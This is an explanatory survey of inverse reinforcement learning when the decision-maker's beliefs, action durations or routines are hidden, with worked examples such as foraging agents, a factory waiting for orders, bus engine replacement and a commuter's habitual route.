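The methods of Choi and Kim and of Djeumou and colleagues require the observer to know the transition probabilities, the probability of each observation in each state, and the expert's initial belief. When they work from recorded behavior, they also need the expert's actions and either its observations or its beliefs. These requirements are realistic for a dialogue system, where Choi and Kim suggest that designers can count transitions and recognition errors in recorded conversations in which a human played the machine. When the expert is a person or an animal in an ordinary setting,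 the observer rarely knows what the expert noticed, let alone how much the expert trusted it.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) removes one of these requirements for a narrower class, Bayesian stopping problems. In these, an agent gathers evidence, then stops and commits to a choice, much as in a single round of Tiger. The paper's algorithms need neither the agent's observation probabilities nor a POMDP solver.

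Outside that class, an observer who misjudges the expert's senses will also infer the wrong reward. If the expert in Tiger trusts its hearing less than the observer assumes, it will wait for more growls before opening a door, and the observer will conclude that it fears the tiger more than it does.

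## Inferring the decision-maker's beliefs along with its rewards

When an observer doesn't know what an agent believes about the world, inverse rational control (IRC) can infer those beliefs and the agent's rewards together from the same behaviour. Neuroscientists developed it to explain why animals often do worse than they could. In *Inverse Rational Control*, Wu, Schrater and Pitkow (2018) assume that the agent acts optimally according to its own model of the world, which may be wrong. Xaq Pitkow, interviewed in *Extracting rational thoughts from behaviour* (Cashin-Garbutt, 2021), defined "rational" in this sense as "optimal but for the wrong model". He described the method as a search through a family of artificial agents, each optimal for a different world. The observer gives them all the animal's task, picks the one that behaves most like the animal, and attributes that agent's assumptions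 and preferences to the animal.

### A forager with the wrong rates

Wu and colleagues' task has two feeding boxes. Food appears and disappears at random in each box, and a colour on the box gives an unreliable hint about whether food is there. The agent can press a button to open a box, walk between the boxes, or rest at a spot halfway. It always knows where it is and what it has just found, but not what a closed box contains.

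For each box the agent therefore needs one number, the probability b that the box holds food. Pressing the button resets b to 0, because the agent takes any food that was there. Let u be the chance that food appears in an empty box during one time step, and d the chance that existing food disappears. If the agent ignores the colours, its belief then changes by

$$b' = u(1-b)+(1-d)\,b = u+(1-u-d)\,b.$$

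In Wu and colleagues' experiment the agent was a simulated one with wrong assumptions:

| | True value | Agent's assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Food appears, first box | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Food disappears, first box | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Food appears, second box | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Food disappears, second box | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| The two colour parameters | 0.40 and 0.60 | 0.42 and 0.66 |

The colours are more informative when their two parameters are further apart. This agent assumes too wide a gap, so it trusts the colours too much. The rates it assumes also make it overestimate the chance of food soon after a press. Without the colours, it would give the first box a 51% chance of holding food after four steps, when the correct figure is 44%. From the ninth step on, it would underestimate the chance, because its estimate levels off at 67% and the correct one at 75%.

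Suppose a simpler agent with the same wrong rates presses as soon as the chance of food times the food's value exceeds the penalty for pressing. If the food's value is twice the penalty, the agent presses after four steps. An agent with the correct rates would press after exactly four steps only if the food's value were between about 2.3 and 2.7 times the penalty. An observer who assumes the agent's rates are correct will therefore overestimate how much it values the food.

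### The likelihood, with the belief unseen

The experimenter knows the true parameters of the task, φ. The agent has its own parameters, θ, which are the rates it assumes, how reliable it expects the colours to be, and its private costs and gains. The observer sees the colours, the food found, and the agent's location and actions.

For a given guess at θ, the observer first solves the belief MDP, as if θ described the real world. This gives the value Q(b, a) of each action at each belief. Wu and colleagues assume a Boltzmann-rational agent, so these values also give the probability π(a | b; θ) of each action. Next comes the rule by which an agent with parameters θ moves from one belief to the next after an action and an observation. The probability of the recorded actions is then a sum over all the sequences of beliefs the agent might have held:

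$$P(a_{1:T}\mid o_{1:T},\theta)=\sum_{b_{1:T}}\ \prod_{t=1}^{T}P(b_t\mid b_{t-1},a_{t-1},o_t;\theta)\;\pi(a_t\mid b_t;\theta).$$

For t = 1, the first factor is the probability of the starting belief. The probabilities of what the boxes actually did depend on φ, not θ, so they don't affect the fit.

An agent that applied Bayes' theorem exactly would have only one sequence of beliefs for each θ and each record, so the sum would have a single term. Wu and colleagues divide the beliefs into a limited number of bins, on the grounds that an animal can hardly tell 70% confidence from 80%, and let the belief drift at random between neighbouring bins. Many sequences are then possible, but the result is a hidden Markov model, and there is a standard way to handle the sum without listing every sequence.

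The algorithm searches for θ by alternating between two steps. It first holds θ fixed and computes how probable each belief was at each moment, given the whole record. It then adjusts θ to make the belief changes and actions more probable under those estimates. The likelihood rises with each round, though the search may stop at a local maximum.

The agent's costs and gains affect only π, whereas its assumed rates affect both factors. Roughly, the assumed rates determine how the agent's belief follows from its experience, and the costs and gains determine what it does with a given belief. Inferring both from behaviour, if it is possible, depends on this difference.

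In the experiment, the agent's reward was 1 for food, −0.3 for pressing the button, −0.2 for each of the two steps between the boxes, and 0.2 for resting halfway. The agent chose actions with β = 5. From 5,000 time steps of its behaviour, Wu and colleagues recovered parameters close to the true ones, and the beliefs they inferred correlated strongly with the agent's real beliefs.

They also built a second agent from the estimated parameters. It chose each action about as often as the original, spent the same share of its time in each place, and waited about as long between presses. This suggests that the fit is good, but it also means that an agent with somewhat different beliefs and costs can behave in nearly the same way. Wu and colleagues note that a higher cost of pressing the button compensates for a higher expected rate of food appearing, because expecting food more often makes the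 agent press more and the cost makes it press less.

### How beliefs and rewards trade off

The problem appears even with a single box. An agent opens the box when the probability of food p times the food's value v exceeds the cost c. A hopeful agent thinks p is 0.5 and values the food at 2c, while a hungry agent thinks p is 0.25 and values it at 4c. Both have pv = c, so they are indifferent, and if they are Boltzmann-rational they open the box half the time. The choice depends on p and v only through their product.

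More evidence about the food might seem to separate the two agents. Suppose the box turns a colour that is L times as likely when there is food as when there is none. By Bayes' theorem the odds of food are multiplied by L, and the agent opens the box when

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,L \ >\ \frac{c}{v-c}.$$

This condition is L > 1 for the hopeful agent and L/3 > 1/3 for the hungry agent, which is equivalent. As long as the cost stays at c, two strictly optimal agents will therefore make the same choice after every colour, even though they disagree about both the probability and the value.

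Varying both the cost and the evidence does separate them. The table gives the highest cost, in multiples of c, at which each agent would still open the box. Red is three times as likely when there is food as when there is none. The last column adds a hungry agent that trusts the colours less and treats red as only 1.8 times as likely.

| What the agent sees | Hopeful | Hungry | Hungry, trusts colours less |
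|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Red once | 1.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Red twice | 1.8 | 3 | 2.1 |
| The food itself | 2 | 4 | 4 |

An observer who knows how the agent interprets red can tell the hopeful agent from the hungry one using one red signal and a range of effort levels. If the agent's trust in the colours is also unknown, the observer needs a second signal, because a hungry agent that trusts the colours less could respond to the first in the same way as a hopeful one. The cleanest solution is to show the agent the food, which fixes every agent's belief at 1, so that only the value it places on the food can explain its choice. All of these methods require the observer to vary the effort by known amounts, for instance by requiring two presses instead of one, and assume that the second press is as tiresome as the first.

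Doubling the portion doesn't help tell the agents apart, because it doubles the expected value of opening the box for both. Changing the real odds helps only if the observer knows how each agent's belief responds to them. Suppose the hopeful agent always has the odds right, and the hungry agent always thinks food is half as probable as it is. If the true probability rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the expected value of opening the box becomes 1.6c for both.

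A second task can also fix one side of the trade-off. The experimenter might put the same food in an open dish, measure how far the agent will walk for it, and use that value for the closed boxes. This adds the assumption that the food is worth the same to the agent in both places.

Boltzmann-rational agents are a little easier to tell apart, because they open the box more often when they have more to gain. The hopeful agent stands to gain 0.5c after one red signal and 0.8c after two, while the hungry agent stands to gain c after one and 2c after two. The second gain is 1.6 times the first for the hopeful agent and twice the first for the hungry agent, so with enough data the observer could tell them apart even without knowing β. However, the evidence then comes entirely from the assumed pattern of the agent's mistakes, which real animals may not follow.

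In the foraging task without the colours, two agents with different beliefs and rewards can behave identically. The first is Wu and colleagues' agent. The second assumes half the appearance rate for each box and a disappearance rate raised by the same amount, so its rates for the first box are 0.10 and 0.20 instead of 0.20 and 0.10. Since u is halved and u + d is unchanged, the second agent's belief is exactly half the first agent's at every moment, and a press still resets it to zero. If the second agent also values food twice as much, every press has the same expected reward for both. They then behave identically however far ahead they plan, and no amount of data can separate them. In units where food is worth 1, doubling its value means halving every other cost and gain and doubling β. The second agent, a pessimist with a button cost of 0.15, is thus indistinguishable from the first, an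 optimist with a cost of 0.3.

The colours break this exact equivalence, because updating on them by Bayes' theorem does not keep one belief at half the other. More informative colours separate the two agents better in practice, but Wu and colleagues chose colours that overlap a good deal so that the agent could not rely on them alone.

### When the observer cannot see what the agent senses

Wu and colleagues' observer sees the same colours as the agent. That is impossible when the uncertainty arises in the animal's own nervous system. Kwon, Schrater and colleagues (2020), in *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics*, treat this case. Their observer sees the true states and the actions but not the agent's observations. Apart from a starting term, the log-likelihood of a complete record, including the hidden parts, is

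$$\sum_t\Big[\ln T(s_t\mid s_{t-1},a_{t-1};\varphi)+\ln O(o_t\mid s_t;\theta)+\ln P(b_t\mid b_{t-1},a_{t-1},o_t;\theta)+\ln \pi(a_t\mid b_t;\theta)\Big].$$

The first term describes the real world and does not depend on θ. The third drops out because Kwon and colleagues make the belief update deterministic, so the observations fix the sequence of beliefs. That leaves the probabilities of the observations and of the actions. The algorithm draws 50 sequences of observations the agent might have had, given its path, its actions and the current θ. It computes the beliefs each sequence would have produced, adjusts θ to make the observations and actions more probable on average, and repeats.

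Choi and Kim had to solve a new POMDP for every guess at the reward. Kwon and colleagues avoid this by training one neural network that takes both θ and the belief as inputs. They train it on tasks with randomly drawn parameters, and it can then output an approximately optimal action for any θ in the range they sampled. The belief consists of a best estimate of the state and a measure of uncertainty, and an extended Kalman filter (a standard approximation to Bayesian tracking) updates both at each step.

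One test of the method used a navigation task called "catching fireflies". A target blinks briefly on the ground of a virtual world and disappears. The agent steers towards the remembered spot and earns a reward if it stops close enough. There are no landmarks, so the agent has to estimate its position from how the ground's texture flows past. With 500 runs of 5 to 15 steps each from a simulated agent, the estimated parameters closely matched the true ones. For two of the parameters, the error roughly halved each time the number of runs quadrupled.

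The simulated agents belonged to the family that the algorithm searches, so the result shows that the fitting works when the hypothesis about the agent is true, but not whether animals fit that hypothesis. Reviewers for NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that published the paper, made much the same complaint and asked for real data. One also wanted a comparison with the earlier, simpler model, and noted that fitting rewards, beliefs and limitations together usually leaves too many possible answers.

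Another, narrower restriction of Kwon and colleagues' model is that the same parameters describe both how noisy the agent's senses are and how noisy the agent believes them to be. The model therefore cannot represent an agent that misjudges its own senses, such as a listener in Tiger who trusts its hearing too little.

Two years later, Chen (2022), in *Rationalizing How Monkeys Catch Fireflies*, applied IRC to data from monkeys that used a joystick to steer through the firefly task. The abstract calls this the first use of IRC on experimental data. The fitted model captured the monkeys' behaviour. According to the fit, a monkey changes how much weight it gives to its senses when the controls behave unexpectedly, and it values targets straight ahead more than targets to the side.

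The trade-off matters for the second finding. A monkey might make less effort to reach a target on its left because the reward there is worth less to it, or because it expects to lose track of its position while turning. The fit can favour one explanation only if the two predict different behaviour somewhere in the data. One way to check would be to give the monkey a visible landmark during some of the turns. If the difference in effort then disappeared, it probably came from uncertainty about position.

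Brain recordings may not resolve the trade-off without an independent way to establish how neurons represent beliefs. In *Rational thoughts in neural codes*, Wu, Kwon and colleagues (2020) connect IRC with neural activity by inferring an agent's beliefs from its behaviour and then using those beliefs to interpret the activity. With simulated agents and simulated neural data, they recovered the internal model, the reward and the way the activity carried out the belief updates. Pitkow told Cashin-Garbutt that connecting beliefs with activity requires a further hypothesis about how neurons represent a belief, which could be as a probability, a logarithm or a set of samples. If the behaviour fits two agents equally well and one's beliefs are always half the other's, the same activity could encode either set of beliefs on a different scale.

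### Other kinds of mistake

IRC attributes poor performance mainly to an agent's wrong assumptions about the world. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) also infer what an agent believes about the effects of its actions but, as Wu and colleagues point out, only for agents that see the full state. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) consider agents that are ignorant or inconsistent. Ignorance fits easily into IRC, because an ignorant agent can still choose well given what it believes. Inconsistency is harder to accommodate. Someone who resolves every morning to skip dessert but eats it every evening is not following a single optimal plan, whatever they believe.

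Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar's *Inverse Decision Modeling* (2023) offers a framework that covers such methods. It borrows a distinction from economics between descriptive models, which capture behaviour as it is, and normative models, which specify optimal behaviour. IRC describes behaviour with a normative model. The framework's main example, inverse bounded rational control, distinguishes limits imposed by the environment from limits in the agent's capacity to reason.

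Each addition makes it possible to explain more behaviour, but also easier to explain it wrongly. Pitkow suggested in the interview that all apparent irrationality might be rational under the right assumptions, if researchers look hard enough for them. He may be right, but an observer who keeps adding assumptions until the behaviour looks optimal has learned little, just as an observer who puts the whole history into the state can fit a reward to any behaviour. The fitted assumptions deserve some trust when they predict choices in conditions that were not used to fit them.

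### The belief as a grouping of histories

In the foraging task without colours, the agent's belief about the box depends only on how many steps have passed since it last pressed the button, not on whether that press yielded food or on what happened before it. An enormous number of histories therefore fall into a few groups, one for each number of steps since the last press, and the agent treats all the histories in a group alike. In this sense, an inferred belief state is an abstraction that the agent uses.

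How an agent groups its histories can be easier to infer than what it believes. The optimist and the pessimist whose beliefs always differ by a factor of two group their histories in the same way. So we can sometimes infer from behaviour which past differences matter to an agent without knowing the probabilities it assigns.

However, the modeller chooses much of the grouping in advance. Wu and colleagues set the number of bins for beliefs, and Kwon and colleagues assumed that the agent remembers only a best estimate and its uncertainty. The fitted model is limited to the groupings these choices allow. Pitkow left learning the representation itself, including which information it can usefully discard, for later work, and expected the results to be harder to interpret.

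Within a given family of models, we can directly test some differences in how agents group histories. Wu and colleagues mention an agent that superstitiously believes the two boxes are linked when they are independent. It believes that finding food in the first box changes the chance of food in the second, so it distinguishes histories that an agent without the superstition would treat as the same. If the animal goes to the second box sooner after finding food in the first than after finding none, with the colours, the timing and its appetite unchanged, it is making that distinction.

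## Choices that take different amounts of time

Some agents see everything relevant and have a reward that doesn't depend on the past, but their actions take different amounts of time. A factory may wait ten minutes or a day for its next order, and a bus company may run an engine for years before replacing it. Their decision problems are semi-Markov decision processes (SMDPs). Inferring the reward is easiest when the observer can see when each action starts and ends. If the agent follows a routine that the observer cannot see, the observer doesn't know those times either.

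### Two jobs

Suppose an agent chooses between two jobs and chooses again whenever it finishes one. The short job takes one step and gives a reward of 1 on completion. The long job takes five steps and gives an unknown reward x on completion. The discount factor γ is 0.9, and the agent always chooses the long job.

An observer who ignores the durations treats both jobs as single steps and concludes that x is at least 1. To account for the durations, the observer compares what the agent would earn by repeating each job forever. Repeating the short job is worth 0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + …, which is 9. Repeating the long job is worth x(0.9⁵ + 0.9¹⁰ + …), which is about 1.44x. The agent's choice therefore implies that x is at least about 6.24.

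The bound is higher than 5 because the agent could have finished five short jobs in the same time, and the first four would have paid sooner. A payment of 1 that comes four steps early is worth as much as 1/γ⁴, or 1.52, at the end. Adding up all five payments in this way gives

$$x\ \ge\ 1+\frac1\gamma+\frac1{\gamma^2}+\frac1{\gamma^3}+\frac1{\gamma^4}.$$

### The optimality condition

The same comparison works in any finite SMDP. Let P(s′, τ | s, a) be the probability that action a, taken in state s, lasts τ steps and ends in state s′. Define

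$$M_a(s,s')=\sum_{\tau}\gamma^{\tau}P(s',\tau\mid s,a).$$

This is the expected discount on arriving in s′ after action a. Let R_a be the list of expected discounted rewards from taking a in each state, and let R_π and M_π be the rewards and discounts under the observed policy π. The value of the policy satisfies V = R_π + M_πV. Each row of M_π sums to at most γ, so the equation has exactly one solution:

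$$V=(I-M_\pi)^{-1}R_\pi.$$

If the agent takes some other action a once and then returns to its policy, it gets R_a + M_aV. The observed policy is optimal exactly when no such deviation helps in any state:

$$R_\pi+M_\pi V\ \ge\ R_a+M_aV\quad\text{for every action } a.$$

Since V is linear in the rewards, so are these inequalities, as in Ng and Russell's method. Their condition is the special case in which every action lasts one step and the reward depends only on the current state. Then M_a is γP_a, R_π and R_a are equal and cancel, and dividing by γ leaves (P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

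The two-job example has only one state, so each matrix is a single number. M is 0.59 for the long job and 0.9 for the short one. The condition is 1.44x ≥ 0.9 + 0.9 × 1.44x, which again gives x ≥ 6.24.

When durations are random, the observer has to average the discounts, not the durations. Suppose the long job takes either one step or nine, with equal probability. Its average length is still five steps, but its expected discount is 0.64 instead of 0.59, because the agent gains more by finishing early than it loses by finishing late. The minimum the agent would accept for the job is now 4.98, but an observer who used the average length would still put it at 6.24.

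The observer also has to know how long the actions that the agent never takes would last, which a record of behaviour does not show. The agent's choice depends on how long it expects each action to take. If it wrongly expects the long job to take three steps, and never learns otherwise, it will choose that job for any reward above 3.35. This is another case of the trade-off between beliefs and rewards, because an observer could mistake the agent's optimism about time for a preference for the long job.

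Potentials remain ambiguous in an SMDP. The observer can add γ^τΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for an action that takes τ steps, and the additions cancel along a path as they did before. Adding the same constant to the reward for every action doesn't change behaviour in a never-ending MDP with steps of equal length, but it can in an SMDP. In the example, suppose x is 6.5, so the agent takes the long job. If both jobs pay 1 more, the short job pays 2 and the long job 7.5. The agent now needs at least 12.48 to take the long job, so it switches to short jobs, which earn the bonus five times as often. An observer therefore can't shift the rewards per action so that the lowest is zero, as it could in the never-ending MDP. A bonus of 1 per time step, whatever the agent is doing, wouldn't change the agent's behaviour.

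### When the reward arrives

An agent can receive its reward at the end of an action or while the action is under way. A builder who gets a fee for a finished house is in a different position from one who gets a daily wage. If an action pays k on completion and r at the end of every step, its expected discounted reward is

$$R(s,a)=k\,\mathbb{E}[\gamma^{\tau}]+r\,\mathbb{E}[\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots+\gamma^{\tau}].$$

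What the observer should conclude from the same choice depends on when the long job pays. If it pays at the end, the agent must value it at 6.24 or more. If it pays evenly over its five steps, a total of 5 is enough, since each step then earns as much as a short job. If it pays everything at the start, 3.69 is enough.

Behaviour under fixed conditions reveals at most the combined quantity R(s, a), not how it divides between k and r. An agent that gets 6.5 at the end of the long job and an agent that gets 1.04 at every step have the same discounted reward, so they will make the same choices. Changing the length of the job separates them. If the long job takes ten steps instead of five and the reward at the end stays the same, the first agent will switch to short jobs, because it would need at least 16.8 to keep choosing the long one. The second agent still gets 1.04 per step and has no reason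 to switch.

### An unknown discount rate

So far the observer has known γ. If both jobs took one step, this knowledge would be unnecessary, because the agent would choose the better-paid job whatever its discount factor. With different durations, the lowest value of x that explains the agent's choice depends heavily on γ:

| Discount factor | Lowest x that explains choosing the long job |
|---|---|
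| Close to 1 | 5.00 |
| 0.99 | 5.10 |
| 0.95 | 5.55 |
| 0.90 | 6.24 |
| 0.80 | 8.21 |
| 0.50 | 31.00 |

A patient agent that mildly prefers the long job's product can behave identically to an impatient agent that strongly prefers it. This is still true if the agents are Boltzmann-rational. An agent with γ = 0.9 and x = 6.24 is indifferent between the jobs, and so is an agent with γ = 0.8 and x = 8.21, so both will take each job half the time.

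An observer who can vary the durations can tell these two agents apart. Suppose the observer shortens the long job to four steps without changing its product. Both agents now prefer it, so the observer raises the pay for the short job until each is indifferent again. The patient agent becomes indifferent at 1.32 and the impatient one at 1.42. This difference is small enough that noisy choices could hide it for a long time. The method also assumes that the agent discounts every step by the same factor.

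Feiyang Wu and colleagues (2023) write in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with the Average Reward Criterion* that earlier IRL methods assume a known discount factor. Their own method instead assumes that the expert maximises its average reward per step. For the two jobs, that criterion gives x ≥ 5, the same answer as a discount factor close to 1. It suits an agent that does the same work indefinitely and is in no hurry, but it gives too low a bound for an impatient agent.

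### A factory that waits for orders

Nguyen and Ghate (2025), in *Inverse Optimization in Finite-State Semi-Markov Decision Processes*, apply a condition of this kind to rewards that depend on a few unknown parameters. Inverse optimisation, a branch of operations research, is the search for parameters of a problem that make a given solution optimal. Nguyen and Ghate start with a complete policy and a rough estimate of each parameter. Among the parameter values that make the policy optimal, they choose those closest to the estimates. Everything else is known, including the discount rate and the distribution of waiting times.

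One example is a manufacturer that receives orders at random intervals. Each unfilled order costs c per unit of time, and the manufacturer can fill all waiting orders together for a fixed setup cost K, however many there are. Its policy is to wait until a certain number of orders have accumulated and then fill them. The example contains both kinds of reward, since the waiting cost accrues over time and the setup cost is charged all at once.

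Time is continuous here, so the discount over a period τ is e^(−ρτ), where ρ is the discount rate. Let m be the average of this discount over the gap between two orders, and let α = (1 − m)/ρ, which is the expected discounted length of the gap. With s orders waiting, the value of waiting for the next one is

$$-\alpha c s+m\,V(s+1),$$

and the value of filling them all is −K + mV(1). The observed policy requires the first to be at least as large below the threshold and the second to be at least as large above it. These constraints are linear in c, K and the values, so the search for the closest parameters is a convex problem that standard solvers handle well.

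To test the method, Nguyen and Ghate fixed c at 1, solved the manufacturer's problem for values of K between 10 and 200, and recorded the optimal thresholds. They then gave the method each threshold and an estimate of 100 for K, and it returned the value of K closest to 100 for which that threshold was optimal. They got similar results when they fixed K at 100 and varied c between 1 and 20.

The method therefore works as intended, but its answer can depend heavily on the estimate. If there is almost no discounting, and keeping one order waiting for an average gap between orders costs 1, then a manufacturer that waits for n orders has an average cost per order of K/n + (n − 1)/2. Waiting for ten is best when K is between 45 and 55. Given an estimate of 100, the method would return 55, even if the true cost was 46. That is reasonable for a manager who trusts the estimate and wants to correct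 it as little as possible. An observer with no estimate would learn only that K is between 45 and 55 times the cost of keeping one order waiting for an average gap, since multiplying both costs by the same number leaves the policy unchanged.

A companion chapter, *Inverse Optimization in Finite-State Continuous-Time Markov Decision Processes* (Nguyen and Ghate, 2026), covers the simpler case in which waiting times are exponential, so the time left does not depend on the time already spent waiting. It uses uniformisation, which adds imaginary events that leave the state unchanged, so that events arrive at the same rate in every state. The result is equivalent to an ordinary MDP with a fixed discount per event. The chapter applies this method to the manufacturer's problem and to routing customers between queues.

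### A handful of papers

Nguyen and Ghate write in their 2025 paper that all published work on inverse optimisation for MDPs had covered only discrete time. IRL addresses nearly the same problem, and some IRL work had already gone further. Tan, Li and Cheng studied IRL in SMDPs in 2017. Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2020) combined IRL with a semi-Markov decision model for real-time strategy games, using the reward as a means of recognising where a moving agent was heading.

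This literature is very small, with no established methods and no record of success with real people. Some papers that mention both IRL and semi-Markov models use them separately. *Human-like Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles at the Intersection* (2022), for instance, uses IRL to learn how human drivers evaluate their options and a semi-Markov model to classify the intentions of nearby vehicles as defensive or cooperative. The forward problem has also received little attention in machine learning. *Deterministic policy gradient algorithms for semi‐Markov decision processes* (2022) calls SMDPs "underexplored" in reinforcement learning.

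### The same problem in economics

Economists have done much more on this problem, which they call dynamic discrete choice. They look for the costs and benefits that explain what firms or people did over time. *Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models in Continuous Time* (Arcidiacono, Bayer and colleagues, 2016) moved the problem from fixed periods to continuous time, in work that first circulated in 2010. The paper uses its model to study how Walmart's entry into the supermarket business changed competition in American cities. *Identification and Estimation of Continuous-Time Dynamic Discrete Choice Games* (Blevins, 2025) lists eleven later applications of similar models, on subjects including television viewing, airlines and the allocation of donor kidneys.

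Continuous time appealed to these economists partly because it made computation easier. If ten rivals each choose between two actions in the same period, a firm has to consider 1,024 combinations. In continuous time no two firms move at the same instant, so the firm has to consider only one rival's move at a time.

In Arcidiacono and colleagues' model, chances to act arrive at random, at an average rate λ. The agent accumulates reward over time between these chances, and when it acts it also receives a one-off reward, which can be negative. Part of this one-off reward is a random shock that only the agent sees. Under the usual assumption about how the shocks are distributed, the choice probabilities have the same form as those of a Boltzmann-rational agent. But choices that IRL usually treats as mistakes are, in this model, rational responses to shocks the observer can't see.

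Blevins illustrates the model with John Rust's 1987 data on a bus company whose manager decides when to replace engines. He divides mileage into 90 bins of 5,000 miles. Let u_k be the reward per unit of time for running a bus in bin k (a negative number, since running it costs money), q the rate at which a bus moves to the next bin, and μ the reward for replacing an engine, also negative. With shocks ε₀ for keeping the engine and ε₁ for replacing it, the value of a bus in bin k is

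$$V_k=\frac{u_k+q\,V_{k+1}+\lambda_k\,\mathbb{E}\max\{\varepsilon_0+V_k,\ \mu+\varepsilon_1+V_1\}}{\rho+q+\lambda_k}.$$

The next event is either a change in mileage or a chance for the manager to act. The expected discounts on these two events are q/(ρ + q + λ_k) and λ_k/(ρ + q + λ_k), respectively, and they play the same role as the entries of M.

Arcidiacono and colleagues assumed that the observer knows λ. Blevins estimates it, which introduces a new ambiguity because a record of replacements omits the times the manager considered a bus and kept its engine. The observer sees only the rate of replacement, which is λ times the probability of replacing the engine at each opportunity. Suppose the company replaces engines in one mileage bin at a rate of one per bus every 20 months. The manager might consider each bus monthly and replace the engine 5% of the time, or consider it every ten months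 and replace the engine half the time. The log-odds of replacement are −2.94 in the first case, meaning the manager usually prefers to keep the old engine, and 0 in the second, meaning the manager is indifferent on average. An observer who assumes the wrong λ will therefore misjudge the cost of replacing an engine.

In the usual discrete-time model, researchers assume that the interval between decisions equals the interval between observations, so a company with annual records makes exactly one decision a year. Blevins points out that the model counts a year in which nothing happened as an active decision to do nothing.

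Irregularly timed decisions are also harder to infer if the observer sees only snapshots. A bus with low mileage readings in January and February might have had no replacements or two. In general, different sets of underlying rates can produce the same monthly probabilities, but Blevins shows that the structure of the problem often rules out all but one set. Mileage can only rise by one bin at a time or return to the first, so 7,832 of the 8,010 possible pairings of one bin with another cannot occur as a single jump. His theorem needs only 44 independent restrictions on the rates, along with a technical condition.

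Even a complete record doesn't fully determine the rewards. With 90 bins and two actions, the observer needs 180 further restrictions to recover the one-off rewards, the values and the rate of decisions not to replace. Assuming that the replacement cost doesn't depend on mileage provides 89. Assuming only two decision rates, one for low-mileage and one for high-mileage buses, provides 88 more. Blevins also assumes that the discount rate is known, and narrows the answer further by assuming that running costs rise in proportion to mileage.

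With these assumptions, he finds in Rust's data that letting the decision rate vary can avoid bias in the estimated costs. The rate is also informative because it describes how often the manager considers a bus. But the evidence for it is indirect and depends partly on the assumed distribution of the unseen shocks, much as the attempt to distinguish a hopeful forager from a hungry one depended on the assumed pattern of its mistakes. A log of the manager's inspections would be better evidence because it would also include those after which the old engine stayed in the bus.

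## Planning with routines the observer cannot see

A bus company at least records when it replaces an engine. When a person follows a routine, nothing in the record marks where the routine began or ended, so the observer must infer from the steps alone which of them were decisions.

Cundy and Filan (2018), in *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, model a person who chooses from a fixed set of options. The set includes every individual action, and each longer option has a set of states in which it can start. The person chooses among the available options with Boltzmann probabilities. Unlike Q*, the value of an option accounts for mistakes the person may make later. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of hierarchical reinforcement learning, describes the same kind of choice between options and individual actions, and adds that options can call other options.

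Cundy and Filan's observer sees only states and single actions, so it has to consider every way of dividing them into options. If it knew where each option started and stopped, it could apply the semi-Markov optimality condition.

### Adding up the possible routines

Suppose a driver wants to get from home to a new shop. The side street takes her to a corner and then to the shop, with one minute for each leg. The main road takes her to a roundabout, then her workplace, then the shop, also with one minute for each leg. The corner and the roundabout each have a wrong turning, which leads to the same next place but takes five minutes instead of one. Each minute gives her a reward of −1, she doesn't discount, and she chooses with β = 0.5. At either junction she takes the right turning 88.1% of the time, and the chance of a wrong turning adds about half a minute to her expected journey time.

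She also has one two-step routine, "drive to work", which starts at home and which she follows without mistakes. At home she therefore has three choices:

| Choice at home | Expected value | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Side street, first step only | −2.48 | 0.421 |
| Main road, first step only | −3.48 | 0.255 |
| "Drive to work" | −3.00 | 0.324 |

The observer sees her drive to the roundabout, the workplace and the shop without a wrong turning. She may have chosen each step separately, which has a probability of 0.255 × 0.881 = 0.225. Or she may have chosen the routine and then the last step, which has a probability of 0.324. The probability of the trip is the sum, 0.549, so the chance that she was following the routine is 0.324 / 0.549, or 59%.

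Cundy and Filan do the same for any record τ and any reward R:

$$P(\tau\mid R)=\sum_i P(\tau\mid o_i)\prod_k \frac{e^{\beta Q(s_{ik},\,o_{ik})}}{\sum_{o'}e^{\beta Q(s_{ik},\,o')}}.$$

The sum runs over sequences of options. The factor P(τ | o_i) is the probability that the options in sequence i, once chosen, produce exactly the recorded steps. The product is the probability that the person chooses those options. Bayes' theorem then gives a distribution over rewards, as in Ramachandran and Amir's method.

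A record of n steps can be cut into pieces in 2ⁿ⁻¹ ways, which is more than half a million for 20 steps. Cundy and Filan's algorithm lists every sequence of options that could have produced the record, so its running time can grow exponentially with the record's length. The observer can sum over these sequences with less computation by working forward through the record and storing, for each point, the total probability of arriving there at the end of an option. Each total can be computed from the earlier ones because the person's next choice depends only on the current state.

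### How a habit can look like a preference

An observer who doesn't know about the driver's routine will use a flat model, in which the driver chooses each step separately. If each minute lowers her reward by 1, this model predicts that she will take the main road on 38% of trips, but she takes it on 58%. To explain the difference, the observer has to conclude that she likes passing her workplace enough to give up 1.6 minutes for it. An assistant that planned her trips with this inferred reward would always take her the long way round, since the detour adds only one minute.

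Cundy and Filan give a similar warning about someone who crosses a city by taxi because taxis have worked well before, and never thinks of borrowing a friend's bicycle. An observer should not conclude that this person enjoys sitting in taxis.

The driver takes the wrong turning 5% of the time on the main road and 12% of the time on the side street. This difference is a clue, but a flat model can also fit it by giving her a particular dislike of the wrong turning at the roundabout.

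Most of the rise from 38% to 58% comes from the Boltzmann rule rather than the driver's skill on a familiar road. Even with no wrong turnings, adding the routine would raise the main road's share to 55%, because the main road would appear twice in the driver's list of choices. An observer who assumes people have too many routines will therefore underestimate how much they like the places those routines lead to. Cundy and Filan acknowledge that Boltzmann choice violates some standard principles of decision-making, but point out that researchers have used it widely to explain human choices.

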